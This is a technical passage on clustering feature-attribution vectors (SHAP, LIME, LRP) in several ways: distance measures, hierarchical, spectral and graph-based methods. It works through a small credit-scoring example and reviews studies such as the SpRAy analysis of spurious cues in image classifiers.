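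Analysts can also drop features. *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) starts from 129 features and clusters on the ten with the largest average absolute Shapley values, ranking the features separately for each type of component failure. Dropping features can reduce noise when the values come from sampling. If 119 minor columns each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, those columns alone put two cases with identical true vectors about 0.8 apart. But it can also remove features that matter a lot to a few people. A condition that changes the score by 3 points but applies to only 1 applicant in 100 has an average absolute SHAP value of about 0.06, so it ranks below a feature that moves every score by 0.1. If the condition is dropped, the clustering misses the small group it would have defined.

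### Models with several classes

With $n$ cases, $p$ features and $k$ classes, the SHAP values form an $n \times p \times k$ table. Lin and Fukuyama flatten it to $n$ rows and $pk$ columns, then compute distances as usual.

Lemaire and Clérot warn against adding up each feature's absolute values across the classes, because the single number this leaves per feature loses the direction of the contributions. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the first class and −1 to the second for one patient, and −1 and 1 for another. Both totals are 2, so the patients look identical, although their flattened vectors are about 2.8 apart.

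When SHAP values explain raw class scores, flattening can also separate cases for reasons that don't affect the prediction. Most such models compute probabilities only from the differences between class scores. If a feature adds 1 to all three class scores for one patient and nothing for another, it favors no class for either patient, but it puts their flattened vectors about 1.7 apart. Subtracting each feature's average across the classes removes this gap. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) avoids the problem by working with the ratios between class probabilities. With three classes, each feature's contribution is an arrow in a plane, and the arrows placed end to end lead from the base prediction to the prediction for the case.

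### Duplicate features

Two features that carry the same information can share the credit, as the debt ratio and the overdraft question did. The effect on distance is simple to work out. If a contribution of $c$ is spread evenly over $m$ features, each gets $c/m$, and together they add a length of

$$\sqrt{m\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^2} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{m}}$$

instead of $c$. Nine copies of a feature worth 3 points therefore count like a single feature worth 1 point. This is why the overdraft question brought A and C closer together: it split a difference of 2 over two features, and $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$.

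Cosine distance also gives less weight to information that is duplicated across features, and ranking the features can push that information down the list. A feature worth 3 points ranks above one worth 1.5, but if the 3 points are split equally among three copies, each copy ranks below the other feature. Z-scoring has the opposite effect. It gives each copy the same spread as any other column, so nine copies contribute three times as much to Euclidean distance as one feature.

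The simplest fix is to add up the SHAP values of related features before computing distances. The sum is $c$ again, and local accuracy still holds. To decide which features to group, an analyst can use a measure of statistical dependence, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) does to make individual explanations easier to read. However, if two related features have SHAP values with opposite signs, summing can cancel them out and hide their effects. The $\ell_1$ distance also works without grouping if the copies share the credit evenly, because $m$ differences of $c/m$ add up to $c$.

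### Do SHAP vectors make better neighbors?

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tests Euclidean distance between SHAP vectors. When a model flags a transaction, an analyst might look at similar past transactions to see whether they turned out to be fraud. The paper simulates an analyst whose confidence in an alert is the share of true positives among its nearest neighbors, with closer neighbors counting for more. It compares SHAP distance with distance in the feature values, either unweighted or weighted by SHAP importance.

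SHAP distance did best on three of four data sets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank. On the fourth, about customers leaving a company, distance based on feature values did better. However, the comparison did not include a distance based only on the model's prediction. Cases with close SHAP vectors must also have close predictions, so some of the advantage may come from finding cases with similar scores, regardless of the reasons for those scores.

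*SHAP and LIME* (Gramegna and Giudici, 2021) compares how well SHAP and LIME vectors separate companies by their risk of default. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attributions.

Their data came from more than 2 million yearly records of small and medium-sized Italian companies. They kept every default but only some of the other records, which left about 139,000 records, including 27,200 defaults. They trained an XGBoost model on 70% of these and computed SHAP and LIME vectors, with 46 entries each, for the other 30%. They then clustered each set of vectors with k-means and with spectral clustering, using a Euclidean distance that rescales every column by its spread.

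Two groups gave the best fit for both kinds of vector, as judged by the silhouette score. This score compares each case's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and has a maximum of 1. Random forests, another kind of tree ensemble, were also trained to predict default from the vectors. Their accuracy was measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

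| Measure | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score, k-means | 0.370 | 0.143 |
| Silhouette score, spectral clustering | 0.370 | 0.141 |
| Average AUC for predicting default | 0.864 | 0.839 |

SHAP vectors did better throughout, and the difference in AUC was statistically significant over 50 repetitions. Only the AUC concerns defaults, however. The silhouette score measures how compact and distinct the groups are, and it would be the same if both groups contained the same share of defaulters. SHAP vectors, unlike LIME's coefficients, are guaranteed to have local accuracy, so the random forest could recover most of what XGBoost had learned just by adding up each vector's entries. This makes the AUC result less surprising.

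*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) reports a similar ordering for k-means. When there are few clusters, LIME explains less of the variance in a model's output than Shapley-based attributions do. That measure favors SHAP for the same reason. Both studies support using SHAP vectors rather than LIME vectors if the groups should follow the model's predictions, but neither tests which method finds the right reasons.

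### Matching the distance to the question

| Question | Distance | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets similar contributions, in size as well as direction? | Euclidean or $\ell_1$ | Keep signs and the common unit; for Euclidean distance, add up related features |
| Who has the same pattern of reasons, strong or weak? | Cosine | Keep signs; set aside cases close to the baseline |
| Which features matter most for whom, in either direction? | Rank-based | Use absolute shares; add up related features first |
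| Who is alike across several models with different units? | Euclidean | Divide each model's columns by one number |

The lender should start with Euclidean or $\ell_1$ distance on signed SHAP values, measured in points, because a small distance then guarantees similar scores. Repeating the clustering with cosine distance would show which groups, such as A and E, differ only in how strongly the same reasons apply.

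## Hierarchical clustering of attribution vectors

After choosing a distance measure, the lender needs a rule for turning distances into groups. Linking everyone within a threshold distance requires the lender to pick the threshold first. Hierarchical clustering finds the groups for every threshold in one run and records them in a tree called a dendrogram. The lender can look at the tree before deciding how many groups to use.

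### Building the tree

The usual version is agglomerative, which means that it builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. Put every case in a group of its own, and compute the distance between every two attribution vectors.
2. Merge the two closest groups, and record the distance between them as the height of the merge.
3. Compute the distance from the new group to each of the other groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one group is left.

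With $n$ cases this takes $n - 1$ merges. Step 3 needs a definition of the distance between two groups, which is called the linkage. *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering* (2020) describes four common choices:

- Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other.
- Complete linkage uses the largest such distance.
- Average linkage uses the mean of all such distances.
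- Ward linkage uses the amount by which the merge would increase the spread within groups.

Ward's measure of spread is the sum of squared distances from each case to the center of its group. If groups $U$ and $V$ have $|U|$ and $|V|$ members and centers $c_U$ and $c_V$, merging them increases the total by

$$\frac{|U|\,|V|}{|U| + |V|}\,\lVert c_U - c_V \rVert^2$$

Of the four credit applicants, A and B have identical vectors, so average linkage merges them first, at height 0. C is 2 away from both of them and 3 away from D, so it joins A and B at height 2. D is 3.61 away from A and B, so its mean distance to the three others is 3.40, and it joins them at that height.

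| Linkage | A and B merge | C joins | D joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Complete | 0 | 2 | 3.61 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 3.40 |
| Ward | 0 | 2.67 | 8.08 |

The order is the same in every row, but on larger data sets the linkages can produce very different trees. Complete linkage best matches the definition of a decision type. If the lender cuts a complete-linkage tree at height $h$, any two members of a group are at most $h$ apart, so each group meets the definition with a tolerance of $h$. This also limits how much the scores within a group can differ, because cases with close vectors have close predictions.

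Average linkage doesn't guarantee this. The group that forms at 3.40 includes A and D, who are 3.61 apart. Single linkage, which gives the same groups as linking every pair within a threshold, can group applicants who are much further apart than the height at which they merge. Suppose ten applicants differ only in the SHAP value of one feature, and each is 1 point from the next. They all merge at height 1, although the two at the ends are 9 apart and their scores differ by 9 points.

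Ward linkage has a different weakness because its formula depends on group sizes. Merging two groups of 100 people each, whose centers are 1 apart, increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 50. Merging two single people who are 9 apart increases it by only 40.5, so Ward linkage would merge them first. This is a risk when an analyst is looking for rare decision types, because Ward linkage can combine two unusual people who have little in common while keeping two large, similar groups apart.

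### Where to cut the tree

Cutting the tree at a given height keeps the merges below that height and undoes the ones above it. For the average-linkage tree there are three possible results, apart from separating A and B, which no cut above 0 can do:

| Height of the cut | Groups |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 2 | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |
| Between 2 and 3.40 | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| Above 3.40 | {A, B, C, D} |

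Three groups separate the applicants the lender refused for their debts (A and B), the one it refused for missed payments (D) and the one it accepted (C). With two groups, C joins A and B, even though the lender accepted C and refused them. All three have clean payment records, and payments move the score more than debts do. The tree can't take the lender's cut-off of 1.5 points into account because the distances don't depend on it.

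Both results describe the model correctly. The two-group cut separates these people by whether they have missed payments, which is the largest difference in how the model treats them. The three-group cut is better for explaining refusals.

A common rule of thumb is to cut the tree where the gap between successive merge distances is largest. The gaps here are 2 (from 0 to 2) and 1.40 (from 2 to 3.40), so the rule gives three groups. But SHAP's own function for ordering cases uses squared Euclidean distance by default. With squared distances, average linkage merges the applicants at 0, 4 and 11.67. The largest gap is now the last one, so the rule gives two groups. The applicants and the order of the merges are the same in both cases, so the rule can't be a reliable way to find the number of decision types.

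Squaring the distances can change the order of merges under average linkage. If one pair of groups has distances of 1 and 5 between its members, and another pair has a single distance of 3.2, the first pair merges first because its mean distance is 3. After squaring, the first pair's mean is 13 and the second pair's distance is 10.24, so the second pair merges first. Single and complete linkage avoid this problem because each uses one distance per pair of groups, and squaring doesn't change which of two distances is larger.

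The lender can avoid groups that mix refused and accepted applicants by clustering only the refused ones. A and B then merge at 0 and D joins them at 3.61, so any cut between those heights separates the two reasons for refusal. Cutting the full tree low enough to avoid mixed groups also works for four people, but it works less well for thousands. Some applicants will probably have scores of 1.49 and 1.51 and almost the same vector, and a cut low enough to separate them would split most decision types into small groups.

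An analyst can also cut the tree at different heights in different branches, splitting one finely and leaving another whole. HDBSCAN automates this kind of choice on a density-based tree.

### Time and memory

Step 1 produces $n(n-1)/2$ distances. For 2,000 people that is about 2 million distances, which take up 16 megabytes at 8 bytes each. The distances would take up about 7 gigabytes for the roughly 42,000 companies in Gramegna and Giudici's test set, and about 36 terabytes for the 3 million rows that Nadel and Wettenstein explained quickly. For tree ensembles, clustering can therefore be a bigger obstacle than computing the SHAP values.

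The simplest implementation searches all remaining pairs before every merge, which takes time of order $n^3$ (*Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering with Exponential Family*, 2015). Faster algorithms for the four linkages above take time of order $n^2$. *Hierarchical Agglomerative Graph Clustering in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) notes that people often call such algorithms optimal, because the table of distances has on the order of $n^2$ entries.

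For complete, average and Ward linkage, the faster method is the nearest-neighbor chain. It starts from any group and moves repeatedly to the current group's nearest neighbor until it reaches two groups that are each other's nearest neighbors. It merges those two and can safely continue from there without searching everything again because, as *ParChain* (2021) explains, a merge changes another group's nearest neighbor only if that neighbor was one of the two merged groups. For single linkage, the shortcut is to find the shortest network of links that connects all the cases.

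SciPy, a widely used Python library, implements these faster algorithms, but its documentation gives a memory cost of order $n^2$ for every linkage. *ParChain* describes a way around this for Ward linkage and for average linkage with squared distances. The program stores only the center and the variance of each group, where the variance is the mean squared distance from the members to the center. The average squared distance between two groups is then

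$$\lVert c_U - c_V \rVert^2 + \operatorname{var}(U) + \operatorname{var}(V)$$

For {A, B, C} and D this is 10.78 + 0.89 + 0 = 11.67, the height at which D joined under squared distances. Memory use now grows in proportion to $n$.

Researchers have developed approximate and parallel methods for much larger data sets, some with billions of points. According to *Chamfer-Linkage for Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* (2026), they usually still judge the quality of those methods against the classical linkages. For many purposes, an analyst can cluster a sample instead.

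### The census experiment

In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues clustered 2,000 people from the census data. They first trained an XGBoost model of 500 trees, each at most six levels deep, to predict from basic demographic data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Then they explained each prediction with TreeSHAP and ran agglomerative clustering on the SHAP values.

Lundberg and colleagues displayed the result as strips of red and blue bars, as in the 2016 paper, with red for features that raised the prediction and blue for features that lowered it. The strips are in leaf order, the order of the people along the bottom of the dendrogram. People with similar SHAP values are near each other, and a group with shared reasons appears as a run of strips with the same pattern. The researchers found several distinct subgroups, labeled a few with the features that defined them,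 and took this as evidence that the method finds people who share factors related to income.

The picture shows that the explanations are not spread evenly across people. But Lundberg and colleagues picked out the subgroups by eye and did not report a height at which they cut the tree, so another reader could draw the boundaries elsewhere. The predictions are also in log-odds, so the tree can separate people with almost the same probability of a high income.

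Leaf order can mislead too, because a tree doesn't determine a single order. Swapping the two branches at any merge leaves the tree unchanged, so a tree with $n$ leaves has $2^{n-1}$ possible orders. The four applicants have eight, including D, C, A, B and D, A, B, C. The second puts D next to A, even though C is closer to D. SHAP's ordering function chooses an order that keeps similar cases close together. SciPy has an option to do the same, but it is off by default because it can be slow on large data sets. Even in the best order, two neighboring strips can belong to branches that merge only at the top of the tree.

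### How much output variance the groups retain

To compare attribution methods with a number, Lundberg and colleagues used $R^2$ as in the 2017 experiment, but measured it on the model's output instead of on real test scores:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_g \sum_{x \in g} \bigl(f(x) - \bar f_g\bigr)^2}{\sum_x \bigl(f(x) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar f_g$ is the average output in group $g$, and $\bar f$ is the average over everyone. Plotting $R^2$ against the number of groups gives a curve, and a higher curve means that cases with different outputs stay in separate groups for longer as the groups merge.

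Applicants A, B, C and D score 2, 2, 0 and 3. Their average is 1.75, and the squared differences from it add up to 4.75. With the groups {A, B}, {C} and {D}, each applicant's score equals their group's average, so $R^2$ is 1. When C joins A and B, the average in that group becomes 1.33 and the squared differences within it add up to 2.67, so $R^2$ falls to 1 − 2.67/4.75 ≈ 0.44. When D joins, all four are in one group and $R^2$ falls to 0.

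Lundberg and colleagues compared SHAP values with Saabas attributions, the older path-based method from the 2017 experiment. The method, which Ando Saabas described in a 2014 blog post, follows a case down each tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in average output. In the fever and cough example, if the tree splits on fever first, the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40, whereas SHAP gives each symptom 30.

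Saabas values can give a feature less credit when the model relies on it more. Suppose a cough now adds another 10 to the risk in that model, with or without a fever, and the tree splits on cough first because cough has become more important. The baseline is 25, and the average rises to 50 after the cough split and 90 after the fever split. The Saabas credit for the cough drops from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

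Two branches of a tree can split on the same features in different orders, which also causes a problem for clustering Saabas vectors. Suppose a tree first splits on sex, then checks fever before cough for women and cough before fever for men, and gives a risk of 80 to anyone with both symptoms. If the symptoms are equally common in both sexes, sex gets no credit. For fever and cough, a woman with both symptoms has Saabas credits of (20, 40) and a man with both has (40, 20), so their Saabas vectors are about 28 apart, while their SHAP vectors are identical. Clustering the Saabas vectors could therefore separate these two people because of the order of the splits, even though the model treats them in exactly the same way.

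The bias grows with tree depth. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when six independent yes-or-no features are all present, and each is present half the time. In a six-level tree, the last feature on the path then gets 32 times as much Saabas credit as the first. Using many trees with different feature orders reduces the bias. Lundberg and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for yes-or-no features, Saabas and SHAP values agree in an infinite ensemble of completely random, fully grown trees. The proof doesn't cover real ensembles, which are finite and have splits chosen to fit the data.

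SHAP values had the higher $R^2$ curve on the census data. They also did significantly better on the Alzheimer's gene-expression data, as in the 2017 experiment, where Lundberg and Lee used 300 trees of depth six. Splits between people whom the model treats alike could explain the gap, because they use up groups without separating different outputs, but neither paper tests this explanation.

### Why a high curve doesn't show shared reasons

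$R^2$ is high for any grouping that puts similar outputs together. If the lender clusters the applicants by score alone, with average linkage, A and B merge at 0 and D joins them at 1. The two groups are {A, B, D} and {C}, and $R^2$ is 0.86, compared with 0.44 for the grouping by SHAP values. But grouping by score puts people refused for their debts together with someone refused for missed payments.

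The reason is clear from how much $R^2$ falls at each merge. When groups $U$ and $V$ merge, it falls by

$$\frac{|U|\,|V|}{|U| + |V|} \cdot \frac{(\bar f_U - \bar f_V)^2}{\sum_x (f(x) - \bar f)^2}$$

The attributions affect which groups merge, but this formula uses only the group sizes and average outputs. If the lender reduces the penalty for missed payments to 2 points, A and D both score 2, and the formula gives zero for merging them. It would also give nearly zero for merging the two routes to the third class in Lin and Fukuyama's simulation, since their average predictions were almost equal. That merge would lose the most interesting result of the experiment but barely move the curve.

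SHAP's higher curve still gives a reason to prefer it to Saabas for this kind of clustering, because it shows that distances between SHAP vectors follow the model's output more closely. To find out whether the model's reasons differ between groups, an analyst would have to compare groups with similar outputs, for example by changing one feature and checking whether the output changes differently in each group. With the reduced penalty, clearing A's debts would lower A's score by 2 points, while D has no high debts to clear.

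### Nested types and early merges

The main advantage of a tree over a single set of groups is that it can contain both broad decision types and finer ones within them. In Lundberg and colleagues' 2019 study of mortality, for example, the clustering placed young people on the left, middle-aged people in the middle and older people on the right. These broad ranges contained smaller groups, including people with early high blood pressure, young people with signs of inflammation and underweight older people.

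This arrangement makes sense given the sizes of the SHAP values. Age had the largest effect on the predicted risk. Being a man raised the logarithm of the risk by about 0.6, roughly as much as seven more years of age, so age differences of several decades account for most of the distance between vectors. A blood pressure reading of 180 raised the logarithm of the risk by 0.2 to 0.6, with larger effects in younger people. That is enough to form a group within an age range, but usually not to outweigh age. A single cut near the top of the tree would separate people only by age range.

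Lundberg and colleagues point out that the smaller groups match known high-risk groups, and that clustering the raw data did not find them. This is encouraging, but a tree built from thousands of people contains thousands of merges, and researchers looking through it are likely to notice the groups they already know.

The algorithm never reverses a merge, so a poor early merge affects the rest of the tree. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) explains that agglomerative methods choose merges based on local patterns, without first accounting for the overall distribution of the data. Suppose four people differ only in the SHAP value of one feature, with values of 0, 2, 3.9 and 6. The closest two are 2 and 3.9, so average linkage merges them first. The person at 0 then joins them at an average distance of 2.95, which leaves the groups {0, 2, 3.9} and {6}. The groups {0, 2} and {3.9, 6} would have kept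 more of the output variance, with an $R^2$ of 0.79 instead of 0.62, but the first merge ruled them out.

If the third person's value is 4.1 instead of 3.9, the closest two values are 4.1 and 6, and the tree ends with the more balanced groups {0, 2} and {4.1, 6}. A change of 0.2 in one SHAP value moves that person to a different group. Estimating SHAP values by sampling can produce errors of that size, so rebuilding the tree from a second set of estimates is worthwhile before interpreting its upper branches. Divisive clustering instead starts with everyone in one group and splits it from the top down. It takes the whole distribution into account when making the broadest divisions, but it needs a second clustering algorithm to decide each split.

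## Graph-based clustering of attribution vectors

Agglomerative clustering merges two groups at a time and never undoes a merge. Graph-based methods first build a similarity graph of all the cases and then divide it into clusters. Each node in the graph is a case, and each link has a weight, which is larger when the two cases' attribution vectors are closer. A good division keeps strongly linked cases together and cuts only weak links.

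### From vectors to a similarity graph

A common choice of weight is the Gaussian kernel:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(x_j) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls, and it has the same unit as the distances. With a width of 1 point, the four credit applicants have these weights:

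| Pair | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A and C, B and C | 2 | 0.135 |
| C and D | 3 | 0.011 |
| A and D, B and D | 3.61 | 0.0015 |

D is only 1.5 times as far from C as A is, but its link to C is one-twelfth as strong. A Gaussian graph therefore depends almost entirely on near neighbors.

Linking every pair of cases takes as much memory as the full table of distances. A nearest-neighbor graph links each case only to the $k$ cases closest to it. For the roughly 42,000 companies in Gramegna and Giudici's test set, using 10 neighbors gives at most 420,000 links, compared with about 880 million if every pair is linked. The links can have Gaussian weights or all have a weight of 1.

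Nearest neighbors aren't always mutual. With $k = 1$, D's nearest neighbor is C, but C's is A or B. All four applicants are connected if one direction is enough for a link, but only A and B are linked if the analyst requires both.

The number of neighbors also limits how small a separate group can be. Suppose eight applicants share a rare reason for refusal and $k$ is 10. Each applicant has only seven others in the group, so at least three of that applicant's neighbors must come from outside it. When all links have a weight of 1, these links count as much as those inside the group.

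### Spectral clustering

The simplest way to judge a division is to add up the weights of the links it cuts:

| Division | Total weight cut |
|---|---|
| {A, B, C} and {D} | 0.014 |
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 0.274 |
| {A, B, D} and {C} | 0.282 |
| {A} and {B, C, D} | 1.137 |

The cheapest cut separates D, the only applicant with missed payments. But checking every division is impossible for more than a few dozen cases, and the cheapest cut often removes a single outlier. Spectral clustering replaces the search with a calculation on a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

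$$L = G - W$$

$W$ is the table of weights. $G$ has each case's total link weight, called its degree, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To see why this matrix is useful, give every case $i$ a number $y_i$. Multiplying out gives

$$y^\top L\, y = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2$$

This sum is small when strongly linked cases have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues make it as small as possible. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an eigenvector of length 1, the sum equals the eigenvalue.

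One eigenvector gives every case the same number, so its eigenvalue is 0. A graph made of several unconnected pieces has one zero eigenvalue for each piece. Real graphs rarely split completely, but several well-separated groups produce several eigenvalues close to 0, followed by a jump called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is an estimate of the number of groups.

For the applicants the eigenvalues are 0, 0.019, 0.414 and 2.137. The largest jump comes after the third, which suggests three groups. The eigenvectors for 0.019 and 0.414 contain these numbers:

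| Applicant | Eigenvalue 0.019 | Eigenvalue 0.414 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | −0.27 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The column for 0.019 separates D from the others, and the column for 0.414 separates C from A and B. The analyst treats each row as a new point and clusters these points with a simple method such as k-means. This gives the clusters {A, B}, {C} and {D}.

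The eigengap looks like an objective way to choose the number of groups, but it depends on the kernel width:

| Kernel width | Eigenvalues | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.019, 0.414, 2.137 | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |
| 2 | 0, 0.945, 2.114, 2.803 | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| 3 | 0, 2.089, 2.983, 3.286 | {A, B, C, D} |

These are the same three groupings that the lender could get by cutting the average-linkage tree at different heights, so picking a width has the same effect as picking a height. The width should depend on how large a difference matters to the lender. If a difference of 2 points on the credit score matters, the width should be well below 2. The lender can then try slightly smaller and larger widths to see which groups remain.

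### Community detection

Community detection methods come from the study of social and other networks. Many of them look for the division with the highest modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,\,j \text{ in the same group}} \left( w_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m} \right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the degree of case $i$ and $2m$ is the sum of all the degrees. The fraction $d_i d_j / 2m$ is roughly the weight that the link between cases $i$ and $j$ would have if links were placed at random without changing any case's degree. Modularity is high when cases in the same group have stronger links than random placement would give them.

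The Louvain algorithm starts with every case in its own group. It moves each case to whichever neighboring group raises modularity most, until no move raises it further. Then it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. The analyst doesn't have to specify the number of groups.

On the applicants' graph, Louvain puts everyone in one group. The link between A and B makes up 78% of the total weight, so A and B have high degrees and C's links to them are only slightly stronger than expected (0.135 compared with 0.125). That small difference is enough for Louvain to add C to their group, and then D. The single group has a modularity of 0, which is higher than the −0.017 for {A, B}, {C} and {D}.

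Most software has a resolution setting that multiplies the expected weight. At 1.1, the best division is {A, B} and {C, D}, because C's links to A and B now fall just short of their expected weight. C's link to D is much weaker, but it exceeds its expected weight, which is almost zero because D has such a low degree. The lender would get a group containing the accepted applicant and the one refused for missed payments, although C is closer to A and B.

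Four cases are an extreme test of a method built for large networks. But comparing link weights with their expected values can also hide rare decision types in large networks. In a graph of 4,000 cases with five links each, all of weight 1, $2m$ is 20,000. If two rare types have 20 members each, each type has a total degree of 100, and the expected weight between them is 100 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.5. A single link between the two types exceeds this, so merging them raises modularity. An analyst who uses Louvain should therefore run it again within each large group.

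### Cutting a minimum spanning tree

A minimum spanning tree connects all the cases without loops, using the smallest possible total distance. For the applicants, it links A to B (distance 0), C to either of them (2) and C to D (3). Cutting the longest link gives the clusters {A, B, C} and {D}. Cutting the next longest as well gives {A, B}, {C} and {D}.

Single linkage produces exactly these groups, so a long chain of applicants can again end up in one group even though its two ends are far apart.

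Bussmann, Giudici, Marinelli and Papenbrock (2021) applied graph-based clustering to lending in *Explainable Machine Learning in Credit Risk Management*. They trained an XGBoost model on data from about 15,000 small and medium-sized companies that had asked for credit, and computed Shapley values for its predictions. They then connected the companies in a minimum spanning tree based on the distances between their Shapley vectors. They report that both risky and sound borrowers form groups with similar financial characteristics.

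Part of this result is unavoidable. Companies with similar Shapley vectors must have similar predictions, so a tree of short links tends to keep risky companies near one another. To find out whether the tree adds anything to a ranking by risk, an analyst would have to check whether branches with similar predicted risk differ in which financial ratios contribute to that risk.

The picture of a spanning tree can also mislead, because every set of vectors has a spanning tree, even a set with no groups. The picture can also place companies with similar vectors far apart. If the vectors form a ring, the tree leaves out one link, and the two neighbors it would have joined end up at opposite ends.

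### When a graph finds groups that centers miss

Graph methods are most useful for long or curved groups. Suppose the contribution of debts to a credit score ranges from −5 to 5, while a past default contributes either −1 or 1. The attribution vectors then form two parallel lines, each 10 points long and 2 points apart. With 101 applicants evenly spaced along each line, each applicant's four nearest neighbors are on the same line as the applicant. The nearest-neighbor graph therefore has two unconnected pieces, one for each value of the past-default contribution.

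A method that assigns everyone to the nearest of two centers instead cuts both lines in half, so each group mixes people with and without a past default. It chooses this split because the average squared distance from the centers is only about 3.1, compared with about 8.3 when the applicants are split by line.

This doesn't make the graph's groups better decision types, because each contains people whose debts lowered their scores by 5 points and others whose debts raised them by 5. A graph method guarantees only that small steps connect the members of a group, so the lender still needs to check how far apart they are.

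The best-known application of graph clustering to attributions uses spectral clustering. Its inventors didn't explain this choice, but Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, suggest that the reason may be spectral clustering's ability to find irregularly shaped clusters.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to find image classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language. A model shows Clever Hans behavior when its correct predictions rest on an accidental cue in the data.

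SpRAy usually works with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of SHAP. LRP starts from a neural network's output and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. At the end, every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output and can be drawn as a heatmap. SHAP values instead add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, so experiments with SpRAy are evidence about clustering attribution vectors in general but don't show that SHAP values would have given the same groups.

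Lapuschkin and colleagues analyzed each kind of object separately:

1. They computed a heatmap for every image.
2. They reduced each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 by adding up the relevance in each region. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. They linked each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbors, with $k$ equal to the logarithm of the number of images, and kept a link if it existed in either direction. All links had a weight of 1. Using distances instead changed the eigenvalues only slightly.
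4. They computed a version of the Laplacian that corrects for differences in degree, and looked for eigengaps.
5. They inspected the clusters, with the help of t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data on a plane and keeps near neighbors together.

The images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network pretrained on a much larger collection of images with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarizes small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models recognized horses almost equally well, with average precision scores of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector model.

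### Four ways to recognize a horse

SpRAy showed four strategies in the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for "horse":

- The model detects a horse and its rider.
- It detects a source tag, a small copyright notice, in upright photographs.
- It detects hurdles and other things found at riding events.
- It detects a source tag in wide photographs.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag near the bottom, and apparently nobody had noticed in years of using the benchmark.

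Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag. For both the raw images and the neural network's heatmaps, the largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one group. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects the distance between two photographs, but it dominates the heatmaps of a model that relies on it. SHAP values had the same advantage in Lin and Fukuyama's simulation.

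Two of the four clusters depend on the same tag, so the clusters don't correspond to four kinds of evidence. The tag probably appears in two clusters because it falls in a different part of the grid in upright photographs than in wide ones. A heatmap records only where the relevance is, so an analyst has to look at the images before counting the kinds of evidence the model uses.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. These tests are much stronger evidence than the clusters alone because they change only the tag.

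Such tests matter because a model can perform better on photographs containing an object without using that object. Both models recognized horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees instead of the hurdles. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump have a tall, narrow outline, and hurdles happen to appear in the same pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't edit out the hurdles, so the evidence about them still rests on the heatmaps.

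### The airplane borders

Manual inspection of heatmaps had already revealed the source tag, so the horse images tested whether SpRAy could find a known problem. In the benchmark's "aeroplane" class, SpRAy found a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues padded wide photographs above and below by repeating the edge pixels. For an airplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue bands. The network's heatmaps had several large eigengaps, and one small cluster had most of its relevance in these bands.

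To check this, the researchers took the same photographs and either mirrored the image at the edge, cropped it to a square, or filled the space with sky blue, a random color or random noise. On average, each of these methods lowered the "aeroplane" output compared with repeating the edge pixels. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least, which fits the idea that the network responds to plain, sky-like borders.

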